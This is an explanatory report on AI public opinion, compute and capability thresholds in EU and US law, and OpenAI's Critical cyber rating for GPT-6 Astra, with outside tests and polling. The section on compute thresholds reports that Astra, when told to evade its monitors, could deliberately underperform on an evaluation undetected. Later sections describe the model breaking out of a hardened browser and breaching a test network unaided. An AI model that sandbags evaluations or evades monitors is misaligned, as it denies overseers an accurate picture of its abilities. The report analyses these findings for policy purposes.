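Shortly before the November midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But people can tell a pollster they oppose something without basing their vote on it, and for AI to change many votes, they would also need to think one party handles it better. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job.

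Data centres were the part of AI that became prominent in major races, the Associated Press reports. Quinnipiac found in March that 65 percent of Americans opposed having one built in their community. Among opponents, 72 percent gave electricity costs as a reason, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. These objections would apply just as much if the models inside were harmless, so a politician could win votes by opposing data centres even if no one had become more worried about what AI can do.

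### Separating the incidents from the warnings

All the September polls came after several other events that could have changed people's minds. Early that month, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea, but President Trump opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. OpenAI also published its Navier–Stokes proof that month, and the election campaign was under way.

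YouGov's evidence suggests that opinion did move in September, and that warnings about AI may have contributed. Its American report described concerns as "rising quickly". YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* looked at British opinion after a week of such warnings. Both this shift and Quinnipiac's flat result can be real, because people can come to see AI's risks as more serious without expecting their own daily life to get worse.

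People may believe AI companies' warnings even if they distrust the companies' leaders. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in those leaders, but only 26 percent of Politico's respondents thought the leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. People may find a company more believable when it criticises its own product than when it praises it. They may also distrust the leaders because the leaders describe AI as dangerous and continue to build it.

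The effects of the incidents and the warnings are also hard to separate because the incidents may have led to the warnings. If the break-ins helped persuade executives to call for a slowdown, they could have indirectly affected public opinion, even among people who never heard of Hugging Face. A poll in August, after the break-in but before the September warnings, would have helped separate the two effects.

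The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults about AI between 16 June and 19 July, and had asked some of the same questions in the spring. Repeating those questions could still allow a better comparison, by showing whether opinion changed more over the summer than it had between the spring and June. Finding out why would require an experiment in which one group reads about the Hugging Face break-in, another reads Amodei's warning, and a third reads neither.

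## How compute and capability thresholds work, and what experts dispute

Lawmakers and AI companies have to decide which models need extra scrutiny even though experts don't yet agree on where danger begins. Most use one of two kinds of threshold, neither of which depends on whether anyone calls the model AGI. A compute threshold applies once the computation used to train a model passes a set amount. A capability threshold applies once tests show that a model can perform a specified dangerous task.

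### Counting training compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Developers can estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, the model first predicts what comes next, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters on each token, in which case only those parameters count.

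Take a model with 100 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens requires about:

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so this model stays just under it. Training on 20 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. The model would cross it at about 16.7 trillion tokens, but nothing special happens to the model at that point. Training on a third more text will probably make the model slightly better at most things. Whether it also becomes more dangerous depends partly on the text. Five trillion tokens of recipes and novels might improve a model's hacking less than a few billion tokens of working exploits, the programs that use a software flaw to break in.

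### The legal thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, a model with "high impact capabilities" counts as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. "General-purpose" is a much lower standard than AGI. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* applies the term to models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train.

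Developers can contest the presumption when they notify the Commission, which they must do within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* explains. Their argument must be about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

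Under *Article 55*, as published by activeMind.legal, a developer whose model keeps the classification must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. The developer must also report problems to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

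The American thresholds are ten times higher. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its threshold covers the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar.

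| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; large companies also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Large companies publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |
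| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 | Report training runs and safety tests to the federal government |

The model with 20 trillion training tokens would be presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but would not count as a frontier model in California, even though it is equally dangerous in both places.

### Selecting models for scrutiny

A compute threshold makes more sense as a filter than as a judgment that a model is dangerous. The EU's presumption picks out models that someone should examine, much as a hospital might offer a cancer scan to everyone over 50. Testing a harmless model takes some of the developer's time and money, but missing a dangerous one could do far more harm, so a filter can reasonably catch many harmless models.

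Even the full "systemic risk" classification compares models with each other and sets no level of harm, so it doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*. A model could lose its place among the most advanced because better ones came out, and still be just as useful to someone attacking a hospital. Anyone who read the classification as a verdict on danger might also conclude that everything below 10²⁵ FLOP is safe, which would make the number a boundary like "real AGI".

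The main argument for using compute is that developers know early how much they will use. They choose the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so they can notify a regulator in time for it to prepare. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. A compute threshold also exempts most developers. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, credits this argument to a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (Ord, 2025).

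Compute is also hard for a model to disguise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. Overall, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, so this doesn't show that it hides its abilities in ordinary tests. But if some future model does, a low test score will be weak evidence that it lacks an ability, and hiding the ability won't change the number of operations used to train it.

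### Small models and efficient training

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable to support a threshold. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she also argued that much of a model's ability comes from how people use it.

*VulnLLM-R* describes a bug-finding model with seven billion parameters. It would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's compute threshold, 16 times as many as the first model in the example above. Small specialised models like this will nearly always fall below such a threshold, however good they are at finding flaws. The Commission could still designate one as a systemic risk, but only if it counted as a general-purpose model.

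Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, or spending more compute when the model is in use, according to a paper by Pistillo and Villalobos that Ansari cites. The last method requires no extra training. The first three lose much of their advantage if the regulator's total includes the compute that went into the earlier models, as a cumulative total can.

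Fixed compute thresholds also go out of date. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run yet, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a modest assumption for current hardware, the run would have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three days and California's threshold in about a month. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU thresholds when necessary to reflect better hardware and algorithms, and the Commission says the 10²⁵ threshold is under review.

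Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold depends on which models the regulator wants to cover. A regulator that wants only the most advanced models has reason to raise it, because more developers can now afford 10²⁵ FLOP, and a threshold fixed there will cover more and more ordinary models. But developers also get more ability from each operation than they used to, so a model needs less compute each year to have a given dangerous skill. That is a reason to lower the threshold if the regulator wants to catch that skill.

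### Compute at the time of use

Running a trained model is called inference. A model can use more compute at this stage by reasoning for longer, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ord uses a rule of thumb for comparing this with the compute used in pre-training, the main stage of training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + (0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference)

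An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. By this rule, the 15-trillion-token model could make up for its smaller training run by using about one and a half times as much compute on each answer. It would then perform as well as the 20-trillion-token model, even though the legal threshold falls between them.

In Ord's more extreme example, someone trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below every threshold in the table, then runs it with 10,000 times the normal inference compute. The rule gives 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8, so the model might perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above every threshold. This would be too expensive for everyday questions, but an attacker might need it for only one or two important tasks.

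In practice, extra inference often stops helping beyond some point. An old model given 100,000 times more compute might not be able to use most of it. But Ord notes that companies were raising this limit quickly, and that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Extra inference also helps most with long tasks and with tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Hacking is often a long task with a checkable result, since an exploit either works or doesn't. Extra inference would probably help less with writing a persuasive speech.

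Ord wrote when larger pre-training runs seemed to be giving disappointing results, and considered what would happen if nearly all further growth in compute went into inference. OpenAI's record training run for Astra makes that extreme case look less likely. Companies can also use inference during training, for example by having a model produce high-quality data to train the next one. That compute can count towards a cumulative training total, so it is less of a problem for the thresholds.

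Existing rules don't count users' inference, the compute used when people run a finished model. Ansari's September 2026 review found that none of the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary approach addresses it. California's total includes the compute a developer uses to train and modify a model, but not users' inference.

Adding inference to the total would change the rule's purpose. Ord points out that a training threshold regulates "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". If inference counted, the same model could fall below the threshold for a user who asks it for a recipe and above it for one who has it work on a break-in for two days. Ord suggests keeping a high threshold for all models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. That would cover Ord's example, but regulators would have to decide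 which models qualify, and there would no longer be a single clear number.

Regulators could instead supervise use directly. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that commercial technology already existed for 15. None was adequate against a state-level actor that ran the model itself. The ratings apply to commercial services, and such controls are much less effective when people run a downloaded model on their own machines.

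Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. According to Ansari, Pistillo and colleagues support thresholds as a practical tool in a second paper, but say they must be combined with capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues propose ways to measure and update the EU's threshold, and describe enforcement at the inference stage as an open problem. Ansari also considers thresholds useful for an initial selection. Few of these writers would use compute alone to decide whether a model is dangerous, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how much a regulator should rely on the initial selection.

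Another reply to the inference argument is that extra inference helps large models too, so the model with the biggest training run may still be the most capable. That is reassuring if the aim is to find the leading models, but less so if the aim is to prevent a specific harm, because a model that can hack a hospital's old computers is dangerous even if another model is better at hacking.

### Company thresholds and the "Critical" rating

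Several AI companies have committed to capability thresholds. OpenAI rates models' dangerous abilities using its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The upper two levels are High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

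These conditions depend on what a model can do, regardless of the size of its training run. OpenAI still has to judge how many systems count as "many" and which ones count as hardened.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company responded immediately with stricter security controls, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and a pause in any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. The threshold therefore changed what OpenAI did before anyone had established that Astra had crossed it.

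OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. While working on them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate tests with human experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the computer the browser was running on.

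Two days later OpenAI released the model. Crossing the Critical threshold triggered stronger safeguards and delayed some training, but it didn't ban the model. On tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still succeeded, so OpenAI also relies on monitoring to catch requests that Astra fails to refuse.

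OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Astra's rating came before his remarks and was based on hacking tests. His view on AGI had no bearing on Astra's ability to break out of a browser.

One weakness of the system is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. Its announcement in August was against its commercial interest, which is some evidence of good faith. California's SB 53 is a partial check. It requires large developers to publish how they judge whether a model's capabilities pose a catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them if they don't follow their own frameworks. But the law lets each company choose its own threshold.

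### An outside test of Astra

Independent evidence came three months after the release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model can discover and exploit a way in by itself. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, this one had no deliberately planted weak points. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the network with a security firm and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

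| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute hadn't seen in its networks before. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results most closely match the second condition, since the network was well defended and no human helped.

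The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A security team might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. The results are therefore good evidence of what the model can do, but weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with the public version.

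The costs also show why counting inference would be difficult. A company might easily spend $168 on an AI agent that reorganises its accounts, so a regulator who looked only for unusually expensive uses would miss a successful break-in at that price.

### Gradual gains and a sudden pass

Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol looks more gradual in another outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, than on Zero Energy, where Astra always succeeded and Sol never did. Irregular tested how well the two models found unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63 percent of easy tasks, 30 percent of medium tasks and 39 percent of hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" tasks. The difficulty levels are evidently rough, since Sol did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones.

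A model has to complete every stage of an attack to get through a network, so a moderate improvement at each stage can take it from always failing to always succeeding. The AI Security Institute had already seen partial progress in April on an easier network, which took 32 steps to attack. Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. The improvement looks gradual when measured by steps but sudden when measured by completed attacks.

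Capability thresholds fit the view that danger grows by degrees, because they track one dangerous skill at a time and set a point at which to act. Compute thresholds track general ability, so they fit that view less well when the dangerous skill is narrow. People who think danger begins with a new kind of system might still favour a compute limit, since it can apply before that system exists. A threshold that leads only to more testing would do little to reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that tests on a weaker system can show how a stronger one will behave.

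Neither kind of threshold depends much on who is using the model, though some of the rules around them do. The Commission can consider the tools a model has access to and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it when deciding whether to designate it, according to the annex that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with plans to extend them to more people who defend computer systems. Two customers can therefore use the same Critical-rated model and get different help from it. People who think the danger lies in how a model is used would recommend something similar, but these limits work only while OpenAI controls access. A thief who copied the model could run it without OpenAI's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing.

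## What the public wants from AI thresholds and safety limits

A government could set a limit on AI at a named category such as AGI, an amount of computing power, a dangerous ability that tests can detect, or a level of risk it won't accept. Pollsters have asked the public about limits resembling all four, and majorities usually support them. But no published poll appears to have made people choose among the four, so there is much better evidence that people want limits than about where they would put them. Specialists haven't settled the question either. Schuett, Choi and colleagues wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

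### Data centres and computing power

The poll question closest to a compute threshold comes from the 2023 AIMS survey of Americans. The Sentience Institute reports that 64 percent supported a worldwide ban on any data centre "large enough to train AI systems that are smarter than humans". The 1,099 respondents' average answer was 4.64 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4 (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*), so support was broad but fairly mild.

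This result doesn't show support for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, 10²⁶ FLOP or any other number. The question defined the limit by whether a data centre could produce smarter-than-human AI, and nobody knows how much computation that requires. Someone who thinks chatbots already outthink people may have wanted to close existing data centres, while someone who thinks such AI would take a thousand times more computing power could support the ban without objecting to any of them.

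The size of a data centre also differs from training compute. The same data centre can produce models above or below a compute threshold, depending on how long each training run lasts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats a limit on how much computing a cluster can do per second as separate from a limit on training compute.

Respondents to the data-centre question were probably reacting to the words "smarter than humans". An AIMS question about banning AGI that is smarter than humans, which did not mention data centres, got almost the same result, with 63 percent in favour and an average answer of 4.66. The data-centre question may therefore mostly measure support for limiting a named category of AI.

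No published poll appears to have explained a compute threshold to people and asked what they thought of it. Vanderbilt University (2023) told American adults that AI depends on large amounts of processing power, but then asked whether the government should regulate Amazon, Microsoft and Google as public utilities (76 percent agreed). In the Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 77 percent of 3,610 registered voters supported an international agency that would set standards for "large-scale AI" and inspect developers for compliance. The term "large-scale" suggests a limit based on size but doesn't specify one.

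To measure public opinion on compute thresholds properly, researchers would have to explain what the FLOP number counts, that a small model can fall below the threshold and still be good at hacking, and what a developer must do above it. People might accept the EU's threshold as a reason to test a model but not as a reason to ban it.

### Standards, bans and no rules

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June. In many questions, respondents had to choose between two policies. Under "mandatory standards", companies would have to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including guardrails against people using AI to make bioweapons and against AI evading human control. A ban would stop companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Under "no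 regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.

| Choice | Prevailing option | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | Standards, 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Banning local data centres or allowing them with no AI rules | Ban, 57% | 21% | 22% |
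| Allowing local data centres with AI guardrails or banning them | Guardrails, 47% | 38% | 15% |

The proposed ban would apply to the next model more powerful than today's, whether or not anyone called it AGI. People who considered everything short of AGI a harmless tool would have little reason to support the ban, yet 63 percent preferred it to no regulation. But they could choose only between those two extremes, and most voters preferred standards to the ban when standards were also an option.

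Eighty-two percent of voters agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 71 percent favoured mandatory safety tests before release. A capability threshold requires more than testing, however, because someone has to decide which test results should stop a release.

The institute describes its work as independent research and polling, but it also wants governments to adopt particular policies. In Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, the institute's executive director, Daniel Colson, welcomed the strong support for "core policy asks". He told Time that people overwhelmingly want a "third path" between stopping AI and giving companies free rein. Mandatory standards are that path, and the question describes them attractively. An opponent of new rules might have described the alternative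 as relying on existing laws against fraud and negligence, which sounds better than "no regulation".

In the institute's January 2025 poll, 48 percent preferred a ban to no regulation and 18 percent preferred no regulation. The share choosing the ban was 15 points higher in June 2026, but the newer poll covered likely voters and described the ban as temporary, so opinion may have changed less than that.

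### Safety and innovation in seven countries

People may support safety rules in a poll because they aren't told what they would have to give up. To address this, researchers can run a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Researchers then compare how often people choose packages with and without a particular feature. The other features average out, so the difference measures how much that feature affects people's choices.

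In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in up to three ways.

| Feature | Options | Average result |
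|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect people from AI harms, or strengthen innovation | Safety ahead by 12 points |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities, or technology firms | Government ahead by about 3 points |
| Where the rules apply | Internationally, or nationally | International ahead by about 3 points |

A 12-point lead means that people chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 percent of the time. These figures understate the preference for safety, because in roughly 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, people must have chosen safety about 60 percent of the time. That is still a much smaller majority than the one for standards over no regulation in the AI Policy Institute's poll, probably because many people want innovation.

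Respondents in every country favored safety, although the difference wasn't statistically significant in China. Other preferences varied more between countries. Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones.

People with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety than people with none of the three. Like the AI experts in Pew's survey, they may expect to benefit more from AI than most people do.

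Lundgren and Tallberg didn't vary which AI systems the rules would cover, so their results can't show whether people prefer a limit based on compute, capability or risk. Researchers could test this with the same method by varying when the rules apply, such as after a certain amount of training compute, after a model breaks into a test network, or once experts call it AGI.

### As safe as flying

In a University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians, 94 percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel (2026), who describes the survey in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, concludes from expert forecasts that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than that standard, equivalent to five Dreamliners (large passenger jets) crashing every day.

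Noetel doesn't show the calculation, but most of it can be reconstructed from the figures in the article. Commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year, so a risk 4,000 times greater means:

4,000 × 150 = 600,000 deaths a year

That is about 1,640 deaths a day, or roughly 330 on each of the five planes. The lowest forecast in the article is a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, about 75 years away. For a 2 percent chance to average 600,000 deaths a year, the catastrophe would have to kill:

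(600,000 × 75) ÷ 0.02 = 2.25 billion people

This is about 28 percent of the world's eight billion people. It could be an average over catastrophes of different sizes. For example, the average would be 28 percent if one in five catastrophes killed everyone and the rest killed a tenth of humanity. Noetel's higher figure is that AI experts consider AI 30,000 times riskier than flying. If that figure comes from the article's 12 percent forecast, it implies a similar toll of about 2.8 billion deaths. The two figures therefore probably come from the same method.

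The result depends heavily on the probability and the death toll:

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Deaths if it happens | Average deaths a year | Compared with aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.25 billion | 600,000 | 4,000 times |
| 2% | 800 million (a tenth of humanity) | 213,000 | 1,400 times |
| 2% | 8 billion (everyone) | 2.1 million | 14,000 times |
| 12% | 2.25 billion | 3.6 million | 24,000 times |
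| 0.1% | 2.25 billion | 30,000 | 200 times |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the mean estimate of existential risk was more than three times the median, so choosing one average over the other would change the answer by the same factor.

Still, Noetel's broader point doesn't depend on the exact figure. If a catastrophe killed 2.25 billion people, its chance of happening by 2100 would have to be about 1 in 200,000 for AI to match aviation's average of 150 deaths a year. Few experts who take the risk seriously would put it that low. But no forecasting method can reliably distinguish a risk of 1 in 200,000 from one of 1 in 2,000, so a regulator that adopted the aviation standard couldn't tell whether AI met it.

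The comparison also depends on counting deaths per year. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million. If a billion people each used AI once a day, 600,000 deaths a year would be about one death for every 600,000 uses, which is 50 times the risk of a flight rather than 4,000 times. The survey respondents may not have meant either comparison, and some probably just meant that AI should be very safe.

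The image of daily crashes is also partly misleading, because aviation deaths happen every year, whereas a 2 percent forecast implies a 98 percent chance that the catastrophe never happens. Treating a small chance of billions of deaths as equal to a steady 600,000 a year is a value judgment. The research on dread suggests that many people would consider the single catastrophe worse.

The Queensland team also asked what people would give up for safety. Eighty percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half wouldn't accept a 1 percent risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

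These answers don't establish a single acceptable level of risk. By the same arithmetic, a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe would still be 1,000 times worse than aviation, so people could support the delay as an improvement without thinking 0.5 percent was safe enough. The delay question also assumed that waiting would reduce the risk tenfold. An expert who valued safety as much as the public does could still oppose a delay if they doubted it would reduce the risk that much or expected AI to save many lives in the meantime.

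### Who should set the limit

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, according to the think tank CFG. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over this role for AI, and that the decision needs democratic deliberation. On this view, being able to estimate the chance of a catastrophe gives experts no special authority to decide what chance everyone else should accept.

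The public doesn't have much confidence in companies or governments. In the Queensland survey, only 23 percent trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe. AIMS respondents gave companies an average trust rating of 3.42 out of 7 and governments 3.09, but the question was odd because it asked how much they trusted governments as one of the "parts" of AI systems. The same respondents tended to agree that governments have the power to enforce AI regulations effectively, with an average of 4.79.

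When people have to choose between government and companies, they usually prefer the government to set the rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 62 percent wanted government-led safety standards and 24 percent wanted company-led ones. Only 16 percent would bar American states from regulating AI. People can distrust the government and still prefer it to companies regulating themselves.

For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "None of the above", which Sargent and colleagues interpret as having no opinion, although it could equally mean distrusting everyone on the list. Among the named options, partnerships between countries, or between government and business, were more popular than private firms or the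 US government alone.

Perceived risk predicts support for strict limits on AI better than trust in government does. Bullock and colleagues found that a one standard deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with a 0.59 standard deviation increase in support for bans on advanced AI, compared with 0.12 for trust in government. Each figure controls for the other factor and for demographic differences. The figures don't prove that worry causes support for bans, because people who dislike AI may agree both that it is dangerous and that it should be banned.

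### How firm these opinions are

Few people have thought about the right size for a data centre or whether a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe is acceptable. According to Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), only 9 percent of Australians had heard of government AI plans such as the country's AI Safety Institute. People may therefore make up an opinion when a pollster asks, and choose whichever option sounds most responsible.

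The main evidence that people aren't making up their answers at random is that results stay similar when the wording changes. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. In Minderoo's survey, 69 percent of Australians chose strict rules over minimal ones when a balanced option wasn't available.

Surveys that give people information first provide better evidence. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey of 1,202 Americans who received briefings and arguments that experts on both sides had reviewed. The arguments against regulating AI that makes important decisions, including that caution would hurt innovation, were convincing to 59 to 69 percent of them. But the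 arguments in favour were convincing to 77 to 84 percent, and 79 percent wanted such AI to pass a government test before anyone used it, compared with 81 percent in the 2024 survey.

This proposal would cover AI that makes decisions in areas such as health care, hiring and criminal justice, however simple the system. It would apply based on how AI is used, unlike any of the four kinds of limit. Large majorities support it, even though a program that screens job applicants is far less capable than AGI.

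These surveys may also agree because their samples are similar. The AI Policy Institute, the Maryland researchers, Lundgren and Tallberg, and AIMS all relied on commercial online panels, and some used the same suppliers. If people who join these panels are unusually keen on regulation, the surveys will share that bias however pollsters word the questions. A Fox News poll eases that worry somewhat, because it also found that voters rank safeguards ahead of innovation, and live interviewers reached about three quarters of its 1,002 voters by telephone.

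The general preference for oversight therefore seems real, but support for a specific limit is less stable. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when only the alternative offered in the poll question changed. A politician could reasonably cite these polls to support testing advanced models before release, but not to justify a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁶.
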